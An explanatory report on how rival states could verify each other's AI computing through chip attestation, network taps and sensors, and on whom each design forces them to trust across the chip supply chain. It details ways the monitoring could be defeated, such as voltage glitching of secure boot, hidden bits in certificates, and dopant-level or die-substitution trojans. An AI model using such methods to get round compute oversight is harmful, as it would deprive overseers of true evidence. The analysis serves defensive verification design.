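# Trust and supply-chain dependence in hardware-based verification of AI computing

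## What is hardware-based compute verification, and whom does it ask states to trust?

Hardware-based compute verification is a proposed way for one state to check how another uses its AI computing power, or "compute". Instruments in or around a data centre's chips record traces of what the chips do, and an outside party compares those traces with what the owner has declared. The idea comes from arms control, where two governments agree on a limit and each wants evidence of the other's compliance before restraining itself. Here the evidence comes from electronics, and those who design, build, update and repair the electronics often answer to one of the two governments.

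No two states run such a system yet. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group with Chinese and Western members, explored how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's AI commitments. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing with today's means, but probably could after five years of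 serious effort.

### Why check the chips

A government that wants to limit AI could restrict data, algorithms, finished models or computing hardware. Hardware is the easiest to watch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them; governments can deny advanced chips to a buyer; and the number of arithmetic operations can be counted and roughly indicates what a model can do. Algorithms are harder to watch because they take up almost no space, and electricity is harder because it has many other uses.

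The scale of AI computing also helps verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call AI development or deployment "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they noted that frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Deployment counts as well as training because serving a model to many users also takes many chips. Testing the public product from outside would miss whatever a company or an army runs in private.

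The rules could take many forms. One type would ban training runs above a set number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared four such proposals, whose thresholds ranged from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Another type would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before mass release. In both cases, inspectors would have much the same job of finding out which models, data and code actually ran on the machines. Current law does not provide for such checks. Ansari found that the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on figures that developers report about themselves.

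Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware needed for a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore think that no regime could hold back a given capability forever, and that verification can at most monitor the frontier while others prepare defences.

### The prover and the verifier

The two sides in verification are called the prover and the verifier, terms taken from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is under examination, and the verifier examines the prover's claims. A prover may be a single company, and a verifier may be an international agency. In the hardest case, each side is a government acting together with its domestic companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, design for roughly that case and assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert the checks. In a reciprocal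 agreement, each state is both prover and verifier.

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the owners and users of large clusters first confidentially declare what machines they have and what they did with them. The verifier then needs to know whether the declared work took place as described, whether it obeyed the rules, and whether the declared machines did anything else. It also needs to know whether the prover has undeclared machines, which monitoring hardware does little to reveal.

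### Three places to collect evidence

An AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and controls it. Whoever holds the signing key can usually update this firmware. A chip may also contain a root of trust, a component and secret key on which the device's other security claims depend. At start-up, this component can block any firmware that lacks an approved signature, a feature called secure boot. Later, it can sign a statement about the chip's identity and the software it is running, which others can check remotely, a process called remote attestation. Baker and colleagues propose extending remote attestation to whole jobs, so that a chip signs a certificate linking a finished model to the code and data that produced it.

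Features built into the chip can monitor more than any other verification method. But in typical designs, the company that sold the chip also approves its firmware, so the verifier's confidence depends on that company. Existing features are also weaker than they appear. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them through firmware interfaces. New features would need new chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for wide deployment.

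A network tap copies the traffic on a data link, either between machines in a cluster or where the data centre connects to the outside world. No prover would hand over that traffic in readable form, since it contains models and customers' data, so designers rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. By handing over the hash, the prover commits to a record while keeping it secret, and any later alteration can be detected because the altered record won't match the hash.

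*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits at the boundary of a data centre. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and passes only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the full records. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the prover must feed the matching records into a secured facility that reruns the work and compares the results. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records will expose at least one false record with a probability of 96 per cent, however much traffic there was in total. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device cannot directly prevent a secret computation inside the data centre, only make it hard to get the results out by wire.

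External sensors, such as power meters, thermometers and electromagnetic probes, record the physical side effects of computing. The verifier compares these records with the readings expected from the declared work and asks about any difference. Sensors work with existing chips and reveal little about a model, but they also prove little about it. Power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

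Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues think specialists could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after perhaps several months of focused effort, partly because such devices do not need the most advanced factories. They concede that nobody knows the cost or difficulty at full scale. Ansari, who surveyed 20 mechanisms, is less optimistic and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

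### One device, two fears

The verifier worries that the evidence could be false. A prover who controls the chip, tap or meter might make it omit things, or might smuggle results past it in a data field that nobody examines. The prover worries about what else the device might do, since a rival wants to install it beside the country's most valuable computers. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues turn both concerns into requirements for a single device. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's secrets.

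Changing the chip supplier shifts the need for trust from one government to the other. Suppose the evidence consists of attestations from the chips in a Chinese data centre. If the chips are American, China has to trust that they report nothing beyond what the agreement allows. If they are made by Huawei, the United States has to trust that they report everything.

Three assurances are at stake, and they serve as the measure for any design:

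- *Integrity*: the evidence is true, with nothing forged and nothing left out.
- *Confidentiality*: the prover's secrets stay in.
- *Availability*: the monitoring and the data centre both keep running.

Integrity is mostly the verifier's concern, and confidentiality is mostly the prover's. Both sides care about availability. The verifier wants the instruments to keep working when they are most needed, while the prover does not want a foreign official, or a foreign company's update server, to be able to stop its computers. Some proposals would deliberately create that power by using chips that work only with a current licence.

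A measure that protects one assurance can weaken another. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, so that they cannot easily send secrets out and no one can reach many of them at once with a hostile command. But a technician then has to bring every security fix to the device in person, and the prover has to decide whether to let the technician in.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a claim to hold. Each item in it depends on a company or an official. A control table, which lists who performs each function and under whose law, is a way to check systematically which of the three assurances each of them could break, and whether they could do it alone.

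### Who makes an AI server

Many companies handle an AI server before it is put to use. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a typical accelerator, the specialised chip that does the heavy arithmetic, is made. Nvidia controls the architecture and the software around it, and the physical design relies on specialised tools and on circuit blocks from other firms. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, may make the main processor. The memory comes from South Korean or American companies, a packaging process joins the parts, and a contract manufacturer builds the finished system. The 2025 market shares in the table below come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the list of assemblers and their locations comes from the Taipei Times (2026).

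| Step | Who does it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia above all; the leading firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators | United States |
| Design software | Three firms with 74% | Mainly United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge processor manufacture | TSMC above all | Taiwan, 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korean and US firms |
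| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron and others | Taiwanese firms with plants in Taiwan, China, the US, Southeast Asia and Mexico |
| Firmware and updates | Chip and server vendors | Usually the vendor's home country |
| Installation and repair | The data centre's operator and its contractors, often with the vendor | The prover's territory |

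Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* similarly reports that, in the middle of the supply chain, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors and essentially controls their packaging.

Assembly has moved more than any other step in the supply chain. China supplied 60.4 per cent of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017 and 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Taiwan, with 36 per cent of US server imports, and Mexico, with 34.5 per cent, have replaced it. But the country listed on a customs form can be misleading. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the same six months, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), so some servers recorded as Mexican may well have passed through factories in both places.

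China's strength in the chip supply chain is in materials. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, and it has already used export controls on gallium as leverage. It is also building its own chip industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes the world's AI chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor but adds that an emerging Chinese supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

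Market share is a poor guide to whom a state has to trust. A gallium refiner can delay production, which threatens availability some years later, but it cannot forge an attestation. The same is true of ASML, despite its monopoly. A firmware engineer with a signing key, or a repair technician alone with a rack, has no market share but may be able to break all three assurances in an afternoon. The chip's designer and manufacturer fall somewhere between these two groups, because they could plant a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit itself.

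States have more choice in the supply chain for monitoring devices. A tap or a power meter does not need TSMC's most advanced process, and Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could make such parts together in an older factory.

### Declared sites only

All of this equipment monitors data centres that the verifier already knows about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their device. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat goes wherever the chance of detection is lowest. Even a flawless tap on the declared sites therefore achieves little if the prover can train the forbidden model at an undeclared one.

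Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most AI computing sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, provided nobody tries to conceal them. Such sites are recognisable because their cooling plant is far too big for the building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their 10,000 estimate for unconcealed sites rests on one analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

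Ownership records can account for most advanced AI chips, but not all of them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace much of the rest, which would still leave around a million chips with no known owner.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore put less effort into searching for secret buildings and more into tracking each chip from the factory to its declared location. This approach covers new chips better than those already sold, and it relies on the factories, most of which are in Taiwan, to keep honest production records.

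## How can one list everyone who controls part of a monitoring design?

An analyst can start by listing the jobs in a monitoring design, then identify the companies and officials who do them. Starting with well-known companies tends to leave out the repair contractor. The six jobs are supplying the hardware, updating its software, controlling physical access, keeping the raw records, approving what leaves the site, and repairing what breaks. Each job gets at least one row in the control table, which also records who could replace the party that does it. The analyst then groups the parties by government and looks for the smallest groups that could defeat each assurance.

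No published work describes this whole procedure. The procedure combines a US government method for analysing collusion among chip suppliers, an assumption in recent verification designs that governments act together with their companies, and arithmetic from cryptography about shared signatures.

### NIST's method for colluding suppliers

The closest thing to a ready-made method comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration of circuit blocks from other firms, manufacturing, testing, provisioning (when someone loads keys and other secret data), deployment and use, and end of life.

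The analyst picks an attacker's aim and a threat that serves it, then identifies the stages at which someone could carry it out. Next, the analyst assumes that everyone who could contribute is colluding and gives that case a severity of 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The analyst then removes colluders to see how far the severity falls. Finally, the analyst chooses which stages to protect, given the cost.

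Rekhi and colleagues first apply this to hardware trojans. Only designers, integrators and manufacturers can insert one into the chip itself. They rate the severity at 10 if all three collude, 8 if the manufacturer isn't involved, and 6 if the designer isn't involved. The designer matters more because a trojan has to stay hidden, and someone who knows the circuit's internals can choose a trigger so rare that ordinary tests never set it off. A manufacturer has to add parts to a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to find. Testers are also critical, because a compromised testing stage would let infected chips reach the market.

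The ranking changes with the threat. In a second case, the attacker wants to steal a chip design that the designer has locked with a secret key. The designer is now the victim, and the chip's ordinary user, who could not insert a trojan, becomes a strong attacker because they have a working chip to experiment on. A control table therefore needs a separate judgement for each assurance, which a single list of risky suppliers would not provide.

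The NIST scale only ranks threats, so the fact that severity drops by four points without the designer and by two without the manufacturer does not mean the designer is twice as dangerous. Rekhi and colleagues leave analysts to build finer scales based on what they care about most, such as how long an attack takes or how likely it is to succeed.

The method also covers only the chip. It leaves out whoever keeps the data centre's records, the official who approves a report before it leaves, and the technician who replaces a board years later. It treats each stage as a separate adversary and does not account for the possibility that one government could give orders to several of them.

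### Six functions, four questions

A monitoring design needs a wider list:

- *Hardware*: who designs, makes and assembles the chip, tap or sensor?
- *Software updates*: who signs new firmware, and who decides whether to install it?
- *Physical access*: who can stand next to the equipment, and who lets them in?
- *Raw records*: who holds the full data behind the hashes or certificates?
- *Approval of outputs*: who decides which findings leave the site, and in what form?
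- *Repair*: who replaces a broken part, and where does the spare come from?

Repair should have its own row, separate from physical access, because a technician has a legitimate reason to open the machine and take something out of it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a monitoring processor for AI chips, protected by a secure enclosure. They suggest special maintenance procedures so that nobody can disguise tampering as a repair.

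The analyst asks four questions about each function. The easiest to answer is usually who performs it, though several companies may be involved. For example, parts of a single AI accelerator may run separate firmware from different makers.

The next question is who could replace that party. A party that nobody could replace has leverage even without cheating, because it can stop work. The power to replace someone is also a form of control. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change who has to approve later updates, so a group that got one such update accepted could control all the updates after it.

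The list should also show which governments have legal power over each party. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technical feasibility of their mechanisms and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which is reasonable for a catalogue of techniques. But in a dispute between states, the holder of a signing key is only as independent as its government allows. Some companies answer to more than one government, so a Taiwanese server maker with a plant in China should be listed under both Taiwan and China.

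The last question is what the party could defeat alone. The analyst assumes that this party is hostile and everyone else is honest, and answers separately for integrity, confidentiality and availability. The analyst disregards the party's good reputation and its commercial interest in keeping customers, and includes anything the party could do, however difficult or unlikely.

### Blocs and minimal cut sets

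A long table of parties can make a design look safer than it is, because the parties may be working together. Computer security usually relies on at least some of the parties being honest. For example, a customer who distrusts a cloud company may still trust the chip maker. Baker and colleagues consider what happens when a government coordinates the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. Many of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually consider.

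A bloc is all the parties that one government could compel or persuade to act together. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats both the prover and the verifier as blocs.

Researchers differ on whether a bloc includes allies. Under the rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, each side distrusts every information-processing chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe blocs whose members trust one another. They think designs with overlapping parts from rival suppliers would work best if there were only two blocs.

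The difference matters most for Taiwan's chip factories. Under the stricter rule, even the United States could rely on very few leading-edge processors. A country could follow that rule for a simple hashing device, but hardly for the AI chips themselves. If it is unclear which side a company is loyal to, each side should make its own table and list that company in the other side's bloc.

A minimal cut set, a term from reliability engineering, is a group of parties that could defeat an assurance together, but could no longer do so if any one of them dropped out. NIST's idea of removing colluders can be turned into a way to find these sets:

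1. Start with all the parties, who together could certainly defeat the assurance.
2. Remove one party. If the rest could still succeed, leave it out. Otherwise put it back.
3. Do the same for every other party. Whoever remains is a minimal cut set.
4. Repeat in a different order, which may turn up a different set.

Eight parties can form 255 groups, which is tedious to check by hand, but three blocs can form only seven. The analyst replaces each party with its bloc and then discards any set that contains a smaller one. For example, a leak that requires an American chip designer and an American agency to cooperate requires only one bloc.

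When a cut set contains a single bloc, the other side has no structural protection against that government. The design could still work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes a covert adversary, a state that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Random checks may deter such a state even where it is technically able to cheat, so the cut sets show where checks are most needed.

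### A worked example: chips that report on themselves

Suppose that China and the United States agree to limit AI training, and the United States wants to verify that a Chinese data centre complies. The data centre uses American-designed chips that run only firmware their designer has signed. The chips attest to each job by issuing a signed certificate of the code, data and model it used. The data centre's operator forwards the certificate to an American verification agency, which checks the signature, compares the firmware's fingerprint with a list of approved values, and reads what the job was.

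Parts of this already exist. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the hardware's owner. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that produces a limited version of the certificates.

Eight parties have a hand in the scheme. The chip designer appears twice in the table because it also signs the firmware.

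| Function | Who performs it | Who could replace them | Whose law | Could defeat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip designer | Nobody for years | United States | Integrity, availability |
| Hardware | Chip manufacturer | The designer, with few alternatives | Taiwan | Integrity, availability |
| Hardware | Server assembler | The designer or the buyer | Taiwan, and wherever the plant is | Integrity, availability |
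| Software updates | Chip designer | A new key holder, if the designer cooperates | United States | Integrity, availability |
| Physical access | Data-centre operator | The Chinese government | China | Integrity, availability |
| Physical access | Guard company | The operator | China | Availability |
| Raw records | AI developer | Nobody, for past jobs | China | Availability, perhaps integrity |
| Approval of outputs | Verification agency | The US government | United States | Integrity, availability |
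| Repair | Repair contractor | The operator | China | Integrity, availability |

These entries are judgements about an imaginary agreement, and some need explaining. The operator has the chips in its building for years. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check wrongly succeeds. A repair contractor could also try this on a board it had taken away to fix. The server assembler builds the board that powers the chip, so it could prepare the attack in advance. A guard could let a saboteur in or unplug equipment, but has no obvious way to forge a certificate.

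The AI developer keeps the code, data and models that the certificates refer to. Anyone who wants to test a model later needs those files, so the developer can prevent the test by losing them. It may also be able to disguise its work. Baker and colleagues say that identifying deliberately obscured models and data is still an open technical problem.

The American parties could compromise integrity by inventing a Chinese training run. This power is easy to overlook because the United States has no reason to help China hide one. The designer could sign firmware that reports a forbidden job that never took place. The agency could put wrong values on its list of approved firmware, which would make honest certificates fail. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the verifier distrusts the designer's values, the two sides could create them jointly by simulating a compliant start-up on hardware that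 protects each side's secrets.

Confidentiality does not appear in the last column. The table leaves out leaks by the prover's own people, a risk that, as Baker and colleagues point out, the prover already accepts in its own data centres. If China inspects everything that leaves the servers except the certificates, secrets could escape only through the certificates. The chip designer's firmware can read the models and could hide pieces of them in the certificates, but these go to the agency, which has no control over what the firmware writes. A leak would therefore require both the chip designer and the agency.

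Such a leak could do damage even at one hidden bit per certificate, because 256 certificates would be enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the network taps send out no timestamps, because the last digits, which nobody can verify, might carry hidden information.

The eight parties belong to three blocs:

- *United States*: the chip designer and the verification agency.
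- *China*: the operator, the guard company, the AI developer and the repair contractor.
- *Taiwan*: the chip manufacturer and the server assembler.

If China assumes that the US government could persuade the Taiwanese companies to help, only two blocs remain. With three blocs, the minimal cut sets are as follows.

| Assurance | Among the eight parties | Among the three blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Designer with agency; manufacturer with agency | United States alone |
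| Integrity | Any one of six parties, perhaps seven | Any one bloc |
| Availability | Any one party | Any one bloc |

The first row includes the manufacturer because a trojan in the circuit could also hide data in the certificates. If the parties are grouped by bloc, that attack would need both Taiwan and the United States. The United States can hide data without Taiwan, so the larger set is redundant and can be removed from the list. Having eight parties therefore protects China much less than the number suggests, because companies and officials under one government design the chip, sign its firmware and read its reports.

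The table is most useful when somebody proposes a fix. Baker and colleagues suggest that when the verifier distrusts the chip vendor, the verifier could approve firmware instead of the vendor. In this example, that would move the power from one American party to another, and the cut sets would stay the same. Requiring a Chinese signature on every update would help more, because the United States could no longer change the firmware alone. But the designer could still have hidden something in the circuit.

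If the chips came from Huawei and a Chinese factory, China could falsify the certificates without any physical attack, and no American party would take part in writing them. Baker and colleagues say that hardware needs the strongest protection when the verifier distrusts its suppliers and the prover operates it. The Huawei version meets both conditions.

### How many signatures are enough?

A common remedy for a party with too much power is to make it share that power. NIST (2019) gives the example of a rogue bank employee who approves high-value transactions. If several people have to sign, that employee cannot approve a transaction alone. In a monitoring system, the parties could share approval of a firmware update, a report that leaves the site, or an order to switch off a chip.

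Suppose that *n* parties hold keys and any *k* of them can approve. Then *k* parties acting together can approve something improper, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block an approval by refusing to sign, since only *k* − 1 signers remain. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, each extra signature required to make abuse harder also makes obstruction easier.

When *k* of *n* signers must approve, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, not the *n* − *k* that Aarne and Petrie give. For example, if two of three signers must approve, one refusal still leaves two who can sign.

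| Rule | Signers who can approve wrongly | Signers who can block | If two signers belong to one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | The bloc can approve or block alone |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | The bloc can approve or block alone |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | The bloc needs one more signer for either |

With 2-of-2 signing, neither signer can approve a harmful update alone, but either can block an urgent security fix and leave every device exposed. A 2-of-3 scheme can withstand one hostile signer, whether that signer wants to approve or to block, and a 3-of-5 scheme can withstand two. More signers also mean more keys to guard, and Aarne and Petrie expect that agreeing on rule changes will take longer.

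A higher threshold does not always make a system safer. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, describe a signing key split into three pieces, all of which are needed to sign. Confidentiality is strong, because two corrupt holders still cannot work out the key. But availability is weak, because one holder can stop all signing by doing nothing. If nobody checks the finished signature, one holder can also spoil it. Brandão and colleagues add that counting corrupt holders is not enough to judge security, since it may be easier to eavesdrop on several devices than to break into one.

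All these figures assume that the signers are independent. If two signers in a 2-of-3 arrangement belong to one bloc, the arrangement gives no more protection than a single signature, because the bloc can approve or block anything without the third signer. A 3-of-5 arrangement is more robust, because a bloc with two keys still needs another signer.

The device cannot check whether signers are independent of each other. Petrie and Aarne's sample code counts valid signatures from different authorised signers and ignores repeats, but two ministries of one government would count as two signers. States therefore have to address this when they decide who gets a key. Aarne and Petrie mention splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect that states would want to make them vote as a bloc.

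If there are only two blocs, extra keys cannot solve the problem. Either the first bloc holds at least *k* keys and can approve alone, or it holds fewer and the second bloc can block approval alone. The two blocs therefore have to accept either unilateral approval or a veto, whatever the values of *k* and *n*. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each of two blocs, that locks itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can falsify a result alone, but either can lock the device by changing its processor's output.

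To escape this choice, the rivals need a third party that neither can control. If three independent blocs each hold one key in a 2-of-3 scheme, no bloc can approve or block alone. Aarne and Petrie point out that two blocs could still join forces and make demands of the third.

A theft in March 2022 shows how hard it can be to know whether signers are independent. The target was Ronin, a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis created for its online game Axie Infinity. Transfers needed signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, an attacker gained control of four validators belonging to Sky Mavis and a fifth run by a separate organisation, Axie DAO. The attacker then took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user was unable to withdraw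 money.

The attacker needed signatures from two organisations' validators but only had to compromise one organisation, Sky Mavis. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* explains that Axie DAO had given Sky Mavis access to its validator the previous November, when the two were working together. Most of that access ended a month later, but the attacker used what remained to obtain the fifth signature. A control table that listed only the owners of the nine validators would not have shown that Sky Mavis had access to Axie DAO's.

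Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight signatures out of nine and planned to add more validators. With nine validators, that change reduces the number needed to block a transfer from five to two, so Sky Mavis, with four, could then block any transfer by itself.

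## What can a chip's designers and manufacturers do to it, and can others detect it?

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which responds to some rare event, and a payload, which then leaks a key, falsifies a reading or stops the chip. Both are made of ordinary circuitry, so they look much like the millions of parts around them. In the example of American chips in a Chinese data centre, the designer and the manufacturer could each falsify certificates or stop the chips without help. Either company would risk exposure by trying this if outsiders could reliably inspect the chips.

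Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan in a chip in real use when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. The best-known suspected case, a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an air strike, is only speculation. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a company that found a trojan in its products might well keep quiet. Academics have built many trojans, some in working chips.

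### Where someone could alter a chip

Designers describe in code what a circuit should do. Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which fixes the position of every part. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto the silicon. Idaho National Laboratory counts more than 500 steps in fabrication, which can take several months. Other companies then test and package the chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, estimates that up to ten parties may handle a chip between the factory and the buyer.

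| Stage | Who has access | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | Firms that sell ready-made circuits | Their own block, which the buyer may be unable to read |
| Design | The designer's staff, and any outside design house | Anything, with full knowledge of how the chip works |
| Design tools | Software vendors | The netlist or layout, during automatic translation |
| Layout files and masks | Anyone who stores, sends or converts the files | Individual parts, after the designer has approved the plan |
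| Fabrication | The foundry | Parts, wiring and the materials themselves |
| Testing and packaging | Testing and assembly firms | Which dies go into the package, and which chips pass |

Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly quantify how much a designer's knowledge helps an attacker. They score the effort of an attack by how much reverse engineering it takes, and halve the score if the attacker works on its own premises. An outside design house with the source code gets 0.5, and a foundry with only the layout gets 1.5. These scores follow from definitions, not experiments, and they leave out the most worrying party, the design's owner, whom Sisejkovic and colleagues assume to be honest. That assumption suits a company protecting its own product, but a state that has to rely on a rival's chip cannot make it.

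*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person with access to the layout files could swap some parts for others, and the factory would then unknowingly make the altered chip. The foundry's entry in a control table therefore covers everyone who can access its file server.

### Changes that are hard to see and impossible to patch

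Many checks compare shapes, but a transistor's behaviour also depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can change what a circuit does without moving any wire or outline, so an ordinary microscope image still looks correct. Some electron-microscope techniques reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting such images at an even quality across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

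Someone could also substitute one of the dies in a chip's package. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI accelerator's package holds several, including the processor and its memory. Cadence, which sells design software, warns that each die passes through several organisations before it reaches the finished system. Someone could replace a small supporting die with one that does the same job but also does something else. The package would look the same from outside, and the chip would pass its usual tests. Inspectors could examine every transistor in the main processor and find nothing, because that die is genuine. To find the substitute, they would have to open the package and check everything in it.

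A software update cannot remove either change. Updates replace stored instructions, whereas the trojan is part of the hardware that carries them out. New firmware might avoid the affected circuit, but only if somebody knows which circuit it is and the trojan doesn't interfere with the firmware. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers also often burn the first start-up instructions permanently into a chip, and that researchers have found flaws in these instructions in Apple's chips that no update can fix. The remaining options they list for bad hardware are to stop using it, revoke its keys, or verify by some other means. An owner who stopped using 100,000 identical chips might have to close the data centre.

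A trojan built into a chip is permanent, which helps inspectors because the manufacturer cannot remotely delete the evidence. Ansari suggests trying to ensure that tampering leaves traces, as nuclear inspectors do, since perfect resistance against a state is unrealistic. A state that plants a trojan has to consider that someone may examine the chip with a better microscope ten years later.

### Checking the design

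Before a chip is made, an equivalence check can prove mathematically that two descriptions of its circuit behave the same way. If the designer's code and the netlist produced from it are equivalent, the translation software has added nothing that changes the circuit's behaviour.

The proof has a known gap, because designers often leave a circuit's behaviour undefined for inputs they think will never occur. Sisejkovic and colleagues warn that an attacker can put malicious behaviour into these cases and the circuit will still pass the check, unless the designer has specified every possible internal state. The main sellers of checking tools are also the main sellers of design tools, so a state that distrusts the design tools may have to distrust the checking tools too. Open-source software can compare code with a netlist, but Sisejkovic and colleagues found none that could compare a netlist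 with a layout.

Equivalence checking also doesn't protect against a dishonest designer, because an honest translation will reproduce any trojan in the original code. To guard against this, analysts can try to prove particular properties of the code, such as that no path leads from a secret key to an output. This works for some leaks but is much harder for availability, because a circuit can fail in countless ways and somebody has to specify the correct behaviour in each case. The proof also covers only the code, so it may miss a trojan that leaks a key through tiny variations in power consumption.

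Running the finished chip on test inputs is easy and worth doing, but it will almost certainly miss tampering that only a rare input triggers. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a tester trying a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Flashbots estimates that even such a simple trigger takes more than 100 logic gates. These take up space on the chip, so an inspector with a microscope might find them.

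### Photographing the chip and comparing it with the plan

The best public test of this idea is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They used four chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing. Engineers name the generations in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer features. Designers assemble a chip from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. On each chip, one team added four cells in places that should have held only filler and replaced six others, and a second team had to find these ten changes.

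Nobody can alter a finished chip in this way, so the first team altered the plans instead. The searchers still had to find ten places where the plan and the chip differed. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with others of the same type.

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where they correctly found seven changes but also had 360 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that on the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

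Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would close the gap. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues tested a new software method on the same images. They reduced each cell to the pattern of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. The method found all 24 replaced cells, but bright flaws in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms.

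| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
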